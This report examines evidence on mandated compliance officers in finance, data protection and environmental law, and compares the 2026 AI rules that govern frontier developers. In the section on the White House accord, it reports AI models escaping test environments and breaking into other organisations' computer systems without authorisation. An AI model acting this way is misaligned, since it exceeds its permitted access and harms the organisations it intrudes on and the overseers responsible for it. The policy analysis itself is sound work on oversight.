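# Do legally required compliance officers improve compliance? The evidence and what it implies for AI oversight

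## What a designated officer is and how its effect is measured

A designated officer is a named person whom a law, a regulator or an agreement requires an organisation to appoint to oversee its risks or its compliance with rules. Large US banks have chief risk officers, investment funds have chief compliance officers, public bodies across the European Union have data protection officers, and some German industrial plants have officers for emissions and accidents. The officer is usually an employee of the organisation, unlike a government inspector or an outside auditor. An AI risk officer would oversee the risks of AI systems, either in a company that trains the most capable models or in an organisation that uses AI in its own work. Some industries have had to appoint designated officers for about half a century, so their experience is the natural place to look for evidence of what an AI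 risk officer might achieve.

People who argue about these requirements often treat three questions as one. The first is whether having an officer helps at all. The second is whether a strong officer helps, where strength means rank, budget, access to information, protection from dismissal and a reporting line to someone senior. The third is whether it helps to require an organisation without an officer to appoint one. A yes to either of the first two does not settle the third. For example, a bank whose directors already worry about risk may hire a strong risk officer and then take fewer risks. A legislator could learn very little from that about a bank whose directors hire one because they must.

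### Three types of officer

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a data protection officer (DPO) advises an organisation on what the law requires, monitors whether it complies, and deals with the data protection authority. *The Data Protection Officer* (Ciclosi and Massacci, 2023) draws on Ciclosi's five years in the job in Italian public administration. It lists seven functions for the role and notes that the officer's enforcement powers are limited. The organisation makes the decisions and pays any fine, even if it broke the law by following its DPO's bad advice.

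A chief compliance officer (CCO) or chief risk officer (CRO) runs a control function, which is a department with staff, policies and, at least on paper, the authority to make other people follow them. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required CCOs at investment advisers and funds in 2003, it wrote that the officer should have enough seniority and authority "to compel others to adhere to the compliance policies and procedures". Not every CCO has that much authority, so the title alone is a poor guide to what an officer can do. *Compliance Officers* (Martin, 2015) recounts how the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets, proposed that CCOs have a duty to enforce policies, but dropped it after commenters objected and required them only to develop and administer the policies.

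An accountable senior manager is an executive who runs an activity and must answer personally when it breaks the rules. The role need not include overseeing anyone else's compliance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), in its *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review Consultation Paper* (2025), describes the country's rules for finance as an individual accountability regime. According to the law firm Simmons & Simmons's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility*, regulators can act against such a manager when the firm broke a requirement, the manager was responsible for the activity in which it did so, and the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. A law can use such accountability instead of a separate overseer or alongside one. The British regime may soon become narrower, since regulators proposed in October 2026 to cut the number of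 roles that face their enhanced checks, according to the Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026).

### Where the idea came from

West German environmental law adopted the company officer early. *Die Betriebsbeauftragten für Immissionsschutz, Gewässerschutz und Abfall* (Stich, 1976) covers three such officers, for emissions, water protection and waste. The three roles were never merged, and an attempt in 2007 and 2008 to create a single environmental protection officer failed along with the wider environmental code, according to Mondaq's *Corporate environmental protection officers don't exist*. German safety law also has a hazardous incidents officer, for plants where an accident could endanger the neighbourhood.

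Data protection followed in 1977. *The German Federal Data Protection Act of 1977* (Riccardi, 1983) describes a company commissioner for data protection who answered directly to the owner or top managers. The employer could not discriminate against the commissioner for using professional judgement. A firm that processed personal data only for its own purposes needed a commissioner if more than five people did the work by computer, or twenty by other means. A firm that processed data commercially needed one whatever its size. Riccardi called the position "equivocal" because the commissioner was an employee who had to side with data protection whenever it conflicted with the employer's wishes.

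The commissioner partly stood in for the state. Authorities could not inspect a firm that kept data for internal use on their own initiative; they had to wait until an affected person brought evidence or the firm's own commissioner asked for help. Many companies welcomed the system because it spared them regular filings with the authorities, according to the privacy profession's association in IAPP's *What will mandatory DPOs look like under the GDPR*. (That article dates the German duty to 2001, but Riccardi was describing it in 1983.)

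Before the GDPR, rules on appointing an officer varied across the rest of Europe. Ciclosi and Massacci report that France made the appointment optional and Italian law had no such role. The GDPR made the appointment compulsory across the EU for public bodies and for organisations whose core business involves certain kinds of large-scale data processing. By 2023 more than 700,000 organisations had registered a DPO, according to a figure cited in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024) by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities.

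The United States first encouraged companies to appoint compliance officers by offering lower fines. Under the federal Sentencing Guidelines of 1991, a corporate offender starts with a culpability score of five points and loses three if it had an effective compliance programme, which must, among other things, have a senior person in charge. The score sets a multiplier on the fine, from 0.05 up to 4. No company had to appoint anybody, but Martin traces the CCO as a recognisable post to this incentive. The SEC made the post compulsory for mutual funds in 2003, after a scandal in which funds let some investors trade rapidly in and out of their shares, harming the other investors. The SEC had seen executives overrule their own compliance staff for business reasons, so it required each fund's CCO to report directly to the fund's board. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis,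 required CCOs at derivatives dealers and led to rules requiring risk officers at large banks.

### What a mandate can specify

Two laws can both demand "an officer" and produce very different people. A mandate can settle, or leave open, any of these:

- Who must appoint. The trigger may be headcount, the kind of activity or the type of licence. German authorities can also order an individual plant to appoint an emissions officer where the general rule does not reach it.
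- Qualifications. The SEC asked for someone "competent and knowledgeable" about securities law. A German environmental authority can insist on a replacement if the officer lacks expertise or reliability.
- The reporting line. A US fund's CCO reports to the board and meets its independent directors at least once a year with no managers in the room. A German emissions officer who cannot agree with the plant manager can go to top management, which must explain in detail if it turns the proposal down.
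- Resources. Guidance from the German town of Heidenheim tells plant operators to give the emissions officer support staff, rooms, equipment and training.
- Protection from dismissal. Only the board can remove a US fund's CCO. German operators cannot dismiss an emissions officer whom they employ, except for serious cause, until a year after the appointment ends.
- Power to stop an activity. A DPO has none. The operator of a German plant may give the hazardous incidents officer authority to take decisions in an emergency, but does not have to.
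- A duty to report outside. The CCO of a US derivatives dealer must send the regulator an annual report on compliance. A fund's CCO owes the annual report to the fund's own board.

The trigger determines how many organisations must hire someone new. The other items on the list affect the officer's strength, and if a law omits one, the organisation chooses how strong its officer will be.

These features can also work against each other. The SEC considered barring fund CCOs from working for the fund's investment adviser, the company whose conduct they would be checking. It decided against this because it reasoned that an outsider would depend on information that had passed through the adviser's senior management, whereas an insider could get it from the trading desk. It also thought managers would be unlikely to consult an outsider before making a business decision. So it accepted the conflict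 of interest and tried to offset it by having CCOs report to the board.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

Comparing firms that have a compliance officer with firms that do not can make officers look more or less effective than they are, because the two groups also differ in other ways. The SEC noted in 2003 that funds and larger advisers typically had comprehensive written policies already, and that many had well-staffed compliance departments. Such careful firms would probably have good records whether or not anyone held the title of CCO. But Martin reports that companies commonly hire a CCO, or upgrade the post, after getting into trouble with a regulator. The data then associate the officer with a bad record that other people created.

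The effect of forced appointments is also hard to measure because firms that already had an officer dilute it. If 80 of 100 similar firms had an officer before a rule required one, the rule added only 20. If each of those 20 firms then cut violations by 30%, total violations across the 100 firms would fall by only 6%, which a researcher could easily miss in noisy data.

Detection is a worse problem for measurement, because an officer who reduces violations may also uncover a larger share of them. For example, a firm that commits 100 violations a year and detects 20% of them records 20. If it hires an officer who cuts violations to 70 and raises detection to 40%, it records 28. Recorded violations rise by 40% even though actual violations have fallen by 30%. With 70 violations, any detection rate above about 29% makes the firm look worse than before. An officer who prevented no violations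 but discouraged staff from reporting them, so that detection fell to 10%, would halve the original number recorded.

Decisions by prosecutors and regulators bias the record further. Martin cites an SEC official who said regulators are less likely to act on isolated misconduct at a company with a sincere compliance programme. For example, the authorities did not prosecute Morgan Stanley after an employee was convicted of bribery, because they thought its internal controls were good enough. Counts of enforcement actions may therefore make firms with officers look more compliant than they are, while counts of what firms find internally do the reverse. Researchers can more safely use outcomes that come to light whether or not an officer looks for them, such as deaths, bank failures or the results of random outside inspections.

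### Comparisons that help, and a ranking of the evidence

Researchers usually deal with differences between firms by using difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in organisations subject to a rule with the change in similar exempt ones. For example, serious accidents might fall from 50 to 40 a year in the firms under the rule, and from 50 to 45 in the exempt firms. The firms under the rule would probably have had a drop of roughly 5 anyway, as the exempt firms did, so the researcher attributes the remaining 5 to the rule. This works only if the outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the rule.

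Officer mandates make that assumption harder to defend. They tend to follow scandals, when the worst firms may already be cleaning up. They also come with other requirements. The SEC's 2003 rules required written policies, annual reviews and a CCO together, with compliance due by October 2004, so a comparison across that date measures their combined effect. The method also doesn't solve the detection problem. If the firm with 28 recorded violations is compared with an otherwise identical firm that made no change and stayed at 20, the officer's estimated effect will be eight extra violations.

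Researchers can also compare companies just above and just below a size threshold. A German company must appoint a DPO once at least 20 of its people regularly work on automated processing of personal data, as TU Dortmund's *Data Protection Officer* explains. Companies with 19 and 21 such people are probably much alike apart from the officer, so a sharp difference in conduct at the threshold would be good evidence of an effect. Managers can spoil the comparison by keeping the count at 19 to avoid the duty, which leaves more reluctant firms in the group just below the threshold. Even without this problem, a result for companies near the threshold may not apply to one with thousands of staff.

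Evidence on designated officers can therefore be roughly ranked by strength. The strongest comes from natural experiments, in which a rule or threshold, rather than the firm's choice, determines who gets an officer. Next are studies that follow the same firms for years and measure what changes when an officer arrives or gains rank. These remove lasting differences between firms, but a firm may have hired then for a reason that also changed its conduct. One-off comparisons of firms with and without officers are weaker still because they leave in all the differences between the two groups. Case histories and inspection findings cannot provide an average effect, but they can show how managers come to ignore an officer, which statistics rarely do.

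Opinions are the weakest evidence of an officer's effect, especially when people are judging their own worth or their own firm's conduct. In the FCA's review, 71% of respondents agreed that the British regime had improved safety, soundness and conduct within firms, and 8% disagreed. Some respondents did not use the survey questions, so the FCA inferred their views from the sentiment of their replies. The figures also reflect only what respondents believed about conduct, because nobody measured the conduct itself.

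The European Data Protection Board acknowledged the same weakness in its survey of DPOs and their employers. National authorities contacted 19,087 DPOs and received replies from 2,382, about one in eight. Most of the answers came from organisations instead, and the Board warned that these may have described compliance more favourably than the organisations' DPOs would have. Answers about compliance were also more favourable in formal investigations than in anonymous mass surveys. Of the 15,108 organisations that replied, 12 admitted to lacking a legally required DPO.

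## What AI laws and agreements require of frontier AI companies in 2026

Companies that train the most capable AI models work under several laws and voluntary agreements, most of them less than two years old. None of the American or European ones requires a company to appoint a risk officer the way the GDPR requires a public hospital to appoint a DPO. A voluntary European code comes closest, describing an executive much like a bank's CRO. California and New York let companies choose their own internal governance but require them to write it down. China requires many companies to register a named person with the regulator but lets each company decide that person's powers. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 calls for an internal safety team but doesn't specify who should lead it.

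### The European code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. These companies must assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but they can decide who does the work. A code of practice gives more detail on these duties. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the code as voluntary but the default way to show compliance with the Act, so a company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

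The eighth commitment of that chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted as part of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), concerns who is responsible for systemic risk. Companies can divide the work to suit their own structure, but the code presumes that a company complies if it does the following:

- A committee of the board, or an independent council, oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
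- The executives who run the risky work, such as the head of research or the head of product, own the risks that it creates.
- At least one other executive, such as a CRO, supports and monitors risk management and has charge of the risk assessments. This executive must not also run research or product development.
- Someone like a head of internal audit checks whether the whole arrangement is adequate and tells the board.

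The code therefore provides for both a separate overseer and accountable senior managers. The board must also ensure that the people with these responsibilities get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters more in AI than in banking because testing a large model takes a lot of it, and product teams want it too.

The code is weaker than a mandate in two ways. First, a company can depart from the recommended arrangement. If it gave risk monitoring to its head of research, for example, it would lose the presumption and would have to persuade the European Commission's AI Office that its own arrangement was suitable. Second, even a company that follows the recommendations exactly can leave its risk executive with little power or protection. The company must decide that a model's risks are acceptable before going ahead with it, but it need not give the executive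 a veto over that decision, a minimum term or any protection from dismissal beyond a general promise not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns. The AI Office can read how the company has allocated responsibility, but the public may never learn the executive's name.

The Commission can fine a provider for breaching the Act, but not for breaching the code alone. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. This gives signatories a reason to take the code seriously, but having an under-resourced risk executive is not in itself a breach of the Act.

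The Act does require one named appointee. A provider based outside the EU, as most frontier AI companies are, must give a written mandate to an authorised representative in the EU, which can be a person or a firm. The representative verifies the technical documentation, keeps a copy and deals with the AI Office. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why, a duty that a DPO does not have. But the representative is not part of the company and works mostly from documents, so it would probably learn about a dangerous model late, if at all.

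### California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025) applies its main duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53* lists the ten topics the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, the use of outside assessors, and the "internal governance practices" that ensure the other measures are carried out. The list does not mention an officer. A company could comply by hiring a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or by giving the job to a product executive, provided it described that arrangement accurately and followed it.

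SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes some of the people who would work for a chief risk officer, and presumably the officer too. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains that a whistleblower who suffers retaliation can sue, and that once the whistleblower makes an initial showing, the company has to prove its case. Large developers must also run an anonymous channel for concerns and share what they receive with their officers and directors every quarter.

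This protection is narrower than what German emissions officers have, because it covers people who disclose a serious danger or a breach of the law. A risk officer fired for repeatedly arguing for delays might have no claim. The penalties are also small. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the framework duty covers and a far smaller share for the largest.

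New York came closer to requiring an officer. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required each large developer to have a safety protocol that designated senior personnel to be responsible for compliance. This was weaker than requiring a compliance officer, since the bill set no reporting line or budget and "personnel" could mean several people, but every large developer would have had to designate someone. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced the protocol with a framework modeled on California's and seem to have removed the duty to designate anyone. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

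Other states may follow. Illinois passed a frontier model safety bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### China's responsible person

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, make providers responsible for the security of their algorithms. A provider must set up internal systems for reviewing algorithms, assessing security and responding to incidents, and must have specialist staff in proportion to the size of the service. A provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must also file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator. The filing system has a field for the person responsible for algorithm security and also collects information about the company's dedicated algorithm-security body. The 2023 rules on generative AI extend the filing duty to public chatbots and similar services.

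So a Chinese AI company that offers a chatbot to the public generally has to give the regulator the name of a responsible person. The algorithm rules do not specify that person's rank, independence or authority over a release. The duty also depends on offering a public service, not on how dangerous the model is, so it might not apply to a powerful model that a company uses only internally. Fines under the 2022 rules range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (very roughly $1,400 to $14,000), which is little for a large company. The regulator's power to suspend parts of a service probably matters more.

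China's network data regulations, which took effect in January 2025, require a much stronger officer. An organisation that handles "important data" must appoint a data security officer who belongs to its management, has relevant expertise and may report directly to the authorities. A frontier AI company could easily fall under these regulations because of the data it holds. But the officer's job is data security, which covers only a small part of what could go wrong with a frontier model.

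### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's preferred term for AI. The accord is about a page long, and Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that it calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models.

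The base layer is a set of internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. These controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into computer systems. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems the team finds. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls separately. An independent board committee receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the problems are fixed.

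Large banks have a similar structure, in which one group takes risks, other groups check those risks, and the board hears from all of them. The accord's most useful feature for a compliance officer is that the people who run and check the controls report to an independent board committee, so bad news can reach the board even if the chief executive doesn't pass it on. But no particular person has to lead the internal team, and the team doesn't have to be independent of the people who build the models. The accord also doesn't guarantee the team a budget or give it authority to delay a release.

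Those gaps could matter soon. Before the signing, three of the signatories had disclosed that their models had got out of test environments. Anthropic alone had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings some months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers. Under the accord, a team whose warnings were dismissed could take them to the board committee. If the committee sided with the executives, the accord would give the team no further recourse.

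The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu describes its terms as telling the companies to police themselves. The accord mentions that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

The accord originally had no dates either. The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some on 3 December 2026, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site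 Semafor, still describes the accord as nonbinding.

The auditors arrive a month before the companies must have any minimum standards to audit against, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The deadline for internal teams may also change little, because several signatories already had safety teams and can probably meet it by pointing to an existing team. If so, the accord will create few new teams and its effect will be hard to detect.

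### The bills in Congress

Three proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026. None is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework would have to describe internal governance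 practices, as in California. An outside auditor would check compliance every year, and the audit report would have to assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for implementing the framework. But the bill's provisions on frameworks and audits do not require the company to designate anyone.

The phrase probably comes from SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required companies to designate senior personnel and to undergo an audit of how well they had done so. The FRONTIER Act borrowed only the audit. It might still lead companies to designate senior personnel, because they would have to publish a summary of the auditor's findings and few executives would want to publish a bad one. In this respect the bill resembles the US Sentencing Guidelines, which gave companies a reason to appoint compliance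 officers without requiring them to.

The July version would also put several people's names on record, but none would be a designated officer. Each large developer would register three points of contact with the Commerce Department, the first of whom would handle inquiries. The lead auditor would sign the annual audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization." That organization would report at least every six months, and a named official there would certify that the report was accurate and omitted nothing important. The Commerce Department and the company would receive the report at the same time, so managers could not soften it first. These provisions would not require any company executive to sign anything comparable.

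Penalties for breaking the transparency and audit rules could reach $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. A company that went 90 days without a required framework could therefore owe up to $90 million.

Representative Lori Trahan, a cosponsor of the July bill, has since proposed a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three proposals because it has no binding federal safety standards.

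Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system under which companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the checking. The SAFE AI Act is still a draft. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. The draft would also place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

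Neither Hashim and colleagues nor the SAFE AI sponsors' announcement mentions a designated officer in these two bills. If the bills do include one, supporters are not emphasizing it. The omission makes some sense because the sponsors want the government to be able to stop a release, which leaves less for an officer to do. An officer could still act earlier, for example by objecting to a training run months before there is a finished model to test.

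None of the three current federal proposals would override stronger state rules. An earlier draft, from June, might have overridden the state laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

### What the rules have in common and what they lack

In the table, "power over release" means authority that a person or team inside the company would hold. "None reported" means published accounts of a bill do not mention the feature.

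| Instrument | Binding? | Named person? | Independence | Resources | Power over release | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety chapter | Voluntary, but a route to meeting a binding law | No, but it describes a risk executive | Risk executive should not run research or product | Staff, money, information, computing power | None | Through the AI Act: up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
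| California SB 53 | Yes | No | Whistleblower protection for risk staff | None | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | From January 2027 | No | None | None | None | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| China's algorithm rules | Yes | Yes, in the filing | None | Specialist staff in proportion to the service | None | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or suspension |
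| White House accord | No | No | Outside auditor and independent board committee | None | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Not law | Points of contact only | Outside auditors and verifiers | None | None | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| MONITOR Act | Not law | None reported | Outside verifiers | None reported | None reported; government approval needed | Government can refuse approval |
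| SAFE AI Act, draft | Not law | None reported | Government evaluators in the company | None reported | None reported; government can block release | Civil penalties and liability for harm |

Most of these instruments define the companies they cover by computing power, revenue or the reach of a service, so a company can usually tell whether it is covered. Their provisions about people inside the company are much vaguer. Only the European code includes a general provision for resourcing the risk function. Under the code and the accord, the people who check the controls also report to the board, but a company can depart from either without breaking a law. California's law is binding, but it requires only that directors receive the concerns staff raise through the anonymous channel.

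Almost none of these laws and agreements set qualifications for the person who oversees compliance inside the company. The FRONTIER Act would require auditors to have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but it would not require the same of the insider whose work they check. A company could put a lawyer with no technical background in charge of deciding whether a model might help someone build a biological weapon.

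The AI laws and agreements also don't protect compliance officers from dismissal, apart from whistleblower rules. German environmental law and the EU's rules for very large online platforms do include such protection. It is missing here partly because there is no officer to protect where a law doesn't require one.

None of these laws or agreements gives an insider the power to stop a release, just as a data protection officer has no power to stop anything. An overruled officer's main recourse is to tell someone outside the company, and the rules provide few ways to do that. In California and under the FRONTIER Act, the company must report safety incidents, so the executives who overruled the officer may also decide whether an event counts as one. The officer could go to the authorities as a whistleblower, at some risk to their career, but has no routine report to the regulator in which to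 record the disagreement.

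## The case for requiring an officer

Supporters of designated officers worry that a company will announce a new goal, such as protecting customers' data, and its staff will carry on much as before because they already have sales targets and deadlines to meet. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) give the example of university departments that now advertise jobs openly while their heads still ask friends for leads. They argue that busy managers will neglect a goal that is everyone's responsibility but nobody's main job. Their remedy, which they take from the sociologist Max Weber, is to appoint a specialist with the authority to pursue the goal.

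### How an officer could help

The simplest benefit is that an officer whose career depends on privacy has a personal reason to keep raising it. An officer who helps set strategy can also object early, while changes are still cheap. Bamberger and Mulligan (2013), in *Privacy in Europe*, point out that legal review traditionally comes after a firm has settled a product's main design and spent much of the money, when few reviewers will tell a client to start again.

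An officer can also get information to the top of the firm. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed heads of privacy at leading firms in the United States, Germany, Spain and France between 2008 and 2012. One American chief privacy officer had 20 full-time privacy staff and directed 300 more people inside the business units. In networks like this, junior staff spotted problems and passed them to specialists. Every German data protection officer in the study dealt regularly with the board. One gave about 70 senior people, including the board members, an hour of in-person training each. Another, who had once reported to the chief financial officer, had more influence after the firm made a board member responsible for privacy, because that director was willing to interrupt colleagues who were thinking only about the numbers.

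People outside the firm benefit from having someone to ask. In Germany, anyone whose data a firm held could contact its data protection officer about a violation, and the officer could ask the authorities what the law required. The American officers spent about half their time with officials, campaigners and privacy officers at other firms. They said they needed these contacts to keep up with what customers expected, since the law set only a minimum.

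Such contacts also helped to build a profession. By 2013 the International Association of Privacy Professionals had more than 12,000 members, offered training and published advice on good practice. Officers who could not fund their own research used what leading companies shared. One officer, for example, saw no chance of getting $500,000 for a research project on customer consent. Officers could share freely because their firms did not compete on privacy.

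A firm could get all these benefits by hiring an officer voluntarily. The argument for a legal requirement is that the firm could later drop the officer, most likely when money is short, because the officer brings in no revenue. German law made that harder by protecting DPOs from reprisals and requiring firms to give them staff, a budget and training. A firm risked a fine of €50,000 if it didn't appoint a DPO or didn't provide enough resources. Some interviewees said that firms preferred an outside DPO because they could cancel the contract. This suggests that the protection for employees had some force, but also that firms knew how to avoid it.

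The requirement also gave DPOs a useful argument. One said regulation "really helped us" because most colleagues accepted that the firm had to obey the law.

### Diversity staff in American workplaces

Supporters can cite the French data protection regulator's study of data protection officers and research on banks with strong risk functions. But some of the most careful evidence for making someone responsible comes from American employers' efforts to get more women and black people into management.

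Kalev and colleagues followed 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. They took staffing figures from the annual reports that larger employers file with the federal government, and asked each workplace when it had introduced any of seven measures. They then estimated how the make-up of management changed after a workplace introduced a measure, allowing for national trends and for changes in factors such as workplace size and the local labour force.

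Three of the measures made someone responsible for progress: full-time diversity staff, a diversity committee, and an affirmative action plan, which sets annual goals and normally has an officer in charge. The other four tried to reduce managers' bias or to help women and minorities make contacts. The table shows the change in the odds that a manager belonged to each group after a workplace introduced the measure.

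| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| Diversity training | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | No clear change | −8% |
| Networking programme | +8% | No clear change | −9% |
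| Mentoring programme | No clear change | +24% | No clear change |

Only full-time staff and committees raised the odds for all three groups. Training, ratings, networking and mentoring each also worked better for at least one group in workplaces that had made someone responsible. But the absolute gains were small. In the average workplace that hired full-time diversity staff, black men's share of management rose from 2.1% to 2.4%, and white women's from 15.7% to 17.1%.

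Lasting differences between the workplaces cannot explain these results, but a change of leadership could. For example, a new chief executive who cared about diversity might both hire the officer and promote more women. The researchers tried to account for such events in the two or three years before each measure began, and their estimates barely changed. A change of leadership in the same year could still bias the estimates.

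A vigilant officer can't distort the staffing figures by finding more problems, but those figures don't measure legal violations. A firm could promote more women and still discriminate illegally against some of them.

The study also offers some evidence about mandates. From 1971 the government ordered federal contractors to write affirmative action plans and told them to put a staff member in charge who had authority, resources and access to top management. Full-time diversity staff raised the odds of black women being managers by about 8% at contractors and 23% at other employers, and the odds for black men by about 10% and 27%. If mandates made officers more effective, we would expect the effects at contractors to be at least as large as elsewhere. For white women the effect looked larger at contractors, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

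Other results favour the mandate. Affirmative action plans helped black men more at government contractors than at other employers. Diversity training lowered white and black women's odds of being in management at other employers, but at contractors it raised the odds for white women and black men. Kalev and colleagues think this was probably because contractors had usually made someone responsible for compliance. But winning a government contract did not in itself make management more diverse.

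These results don't directly test forced appointment, because employers choose whether to bid for contracts and the rules did not require full-time diversity staff. The contractors' plans may also have already produced some of the gains that full-time staff would otherwise have added. Still, anyone who cites the study in favour of a mandate has to explain why full-time staff did less for black managers at contractors, which were subject to government rules.

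Committees did more for women than full-time staff did, and they required no new employees. So the study is good evidence for making somebody responsible, but weaker evidence for requiring a single named officer.

### Privacy officers in Germany and the United States

Bamberger and Mulligan's interviewees had jobs much closer to a compliance officer's, but their accounts are weaker evidence. The researchers asked academics, lawyers, regulators, campaigners and journalists to name the leaders in the field, and interviewed the people they named. They did not intend the sample to represent ordinary firms. They also read internal documents and talked to managers and engineers, which gives some check on what the officers said about their own importance. But they did not measure whether firms with influential officers broke privacy law less often.

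The interviews do show how much the job had changed. In 1994 a study of seven American companies found middle managers improvising. One admitted that they usually didn't know the right answer and would "just try something". By 2012 the leading American firms had senior privacy officers with wide discretion. In *Why Are German and U.S. Practices so Similar*, Mulligan and Bamberger draw on almost 100 interviews in five countries and conclude that privacy officers had the most power in Germany and the United States.

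The two countries had very different laws, but both left firms to work out a lot for themselves. Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy on the Ground* contrasts them with France and Spain, where rules were more detailed and firms focused more narrowly on compliance. The American officers gained power from this uncertainty because their bosses needed an expert to interpret what customers and regulators would expect next. One officer's bosses asked for a wonderful privacy programme and added, "you tell us what that means".

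This comparison is a problem for supporters of a mandate. German law had required firms to have a DPO since 1977, while the United States had no general privacy law, yet the leading firms in both countries had officers with similar influence. Many German firms also ignored the requirement. One interviewee said "who cares?" about the likely fine of roughly €10,000, and guessed that more than half of the companies had no DPO.

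The German officers said they had become powerful only in recent years. Mulligan and Bamberger conclude that the legal duty to appoint an officer created the position but did not by itself make the officer powerful. Giving officers power also took higher fines, laws that made companies disclose data breaches, and the bad publicity that followed those disclosures. Works councils and consumer groups could then use that publicity to pressure firms.

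A supporter could reply that the mandate put officers in place before they were needed. When the scandals came, a German firm with a DPO already had someone who understood its data and could tell the board what to fix. DPOs at firms that had been through a scandal reported gaining authority and money. This seems to me the best argument from the interviews for a mandate, but it is weaker because leading American firms created a comparable post in about a decade without a general requirement.

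### The argument for AI companies

For AI companies, the fullest version of the argument builds on the "three lines of defence", a way of dividing up risk management that is common in banking. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, explains how an AI company could use it:

- The researchers and product managers who build the models form the first line, and manage the risks that their work creates.
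- Risk and compliance staff form the second. They help the first line and challenge its decisions.
- Internal auditors form the third. They check everyone else's work and report to the board.

A chief risk officer would be the one person accountable for the risk management process and report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The EU's code of practice has since recommended a similar structure.

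Schuett expects this to help in ways familiar to privacy officers. Without clear responsibilities, two teams may each assume that the other is handling a risk. Directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them, so they need an ally inside the company who doesn't answer to those executives. Schuett gives that role to internal audit. Outside auditors may lack context, companies may not want to show them unreleased research, and an audit covers only one point in time. By this reasoning, the external auditors promised under the White House accord should add to internal oversight, not replace it.

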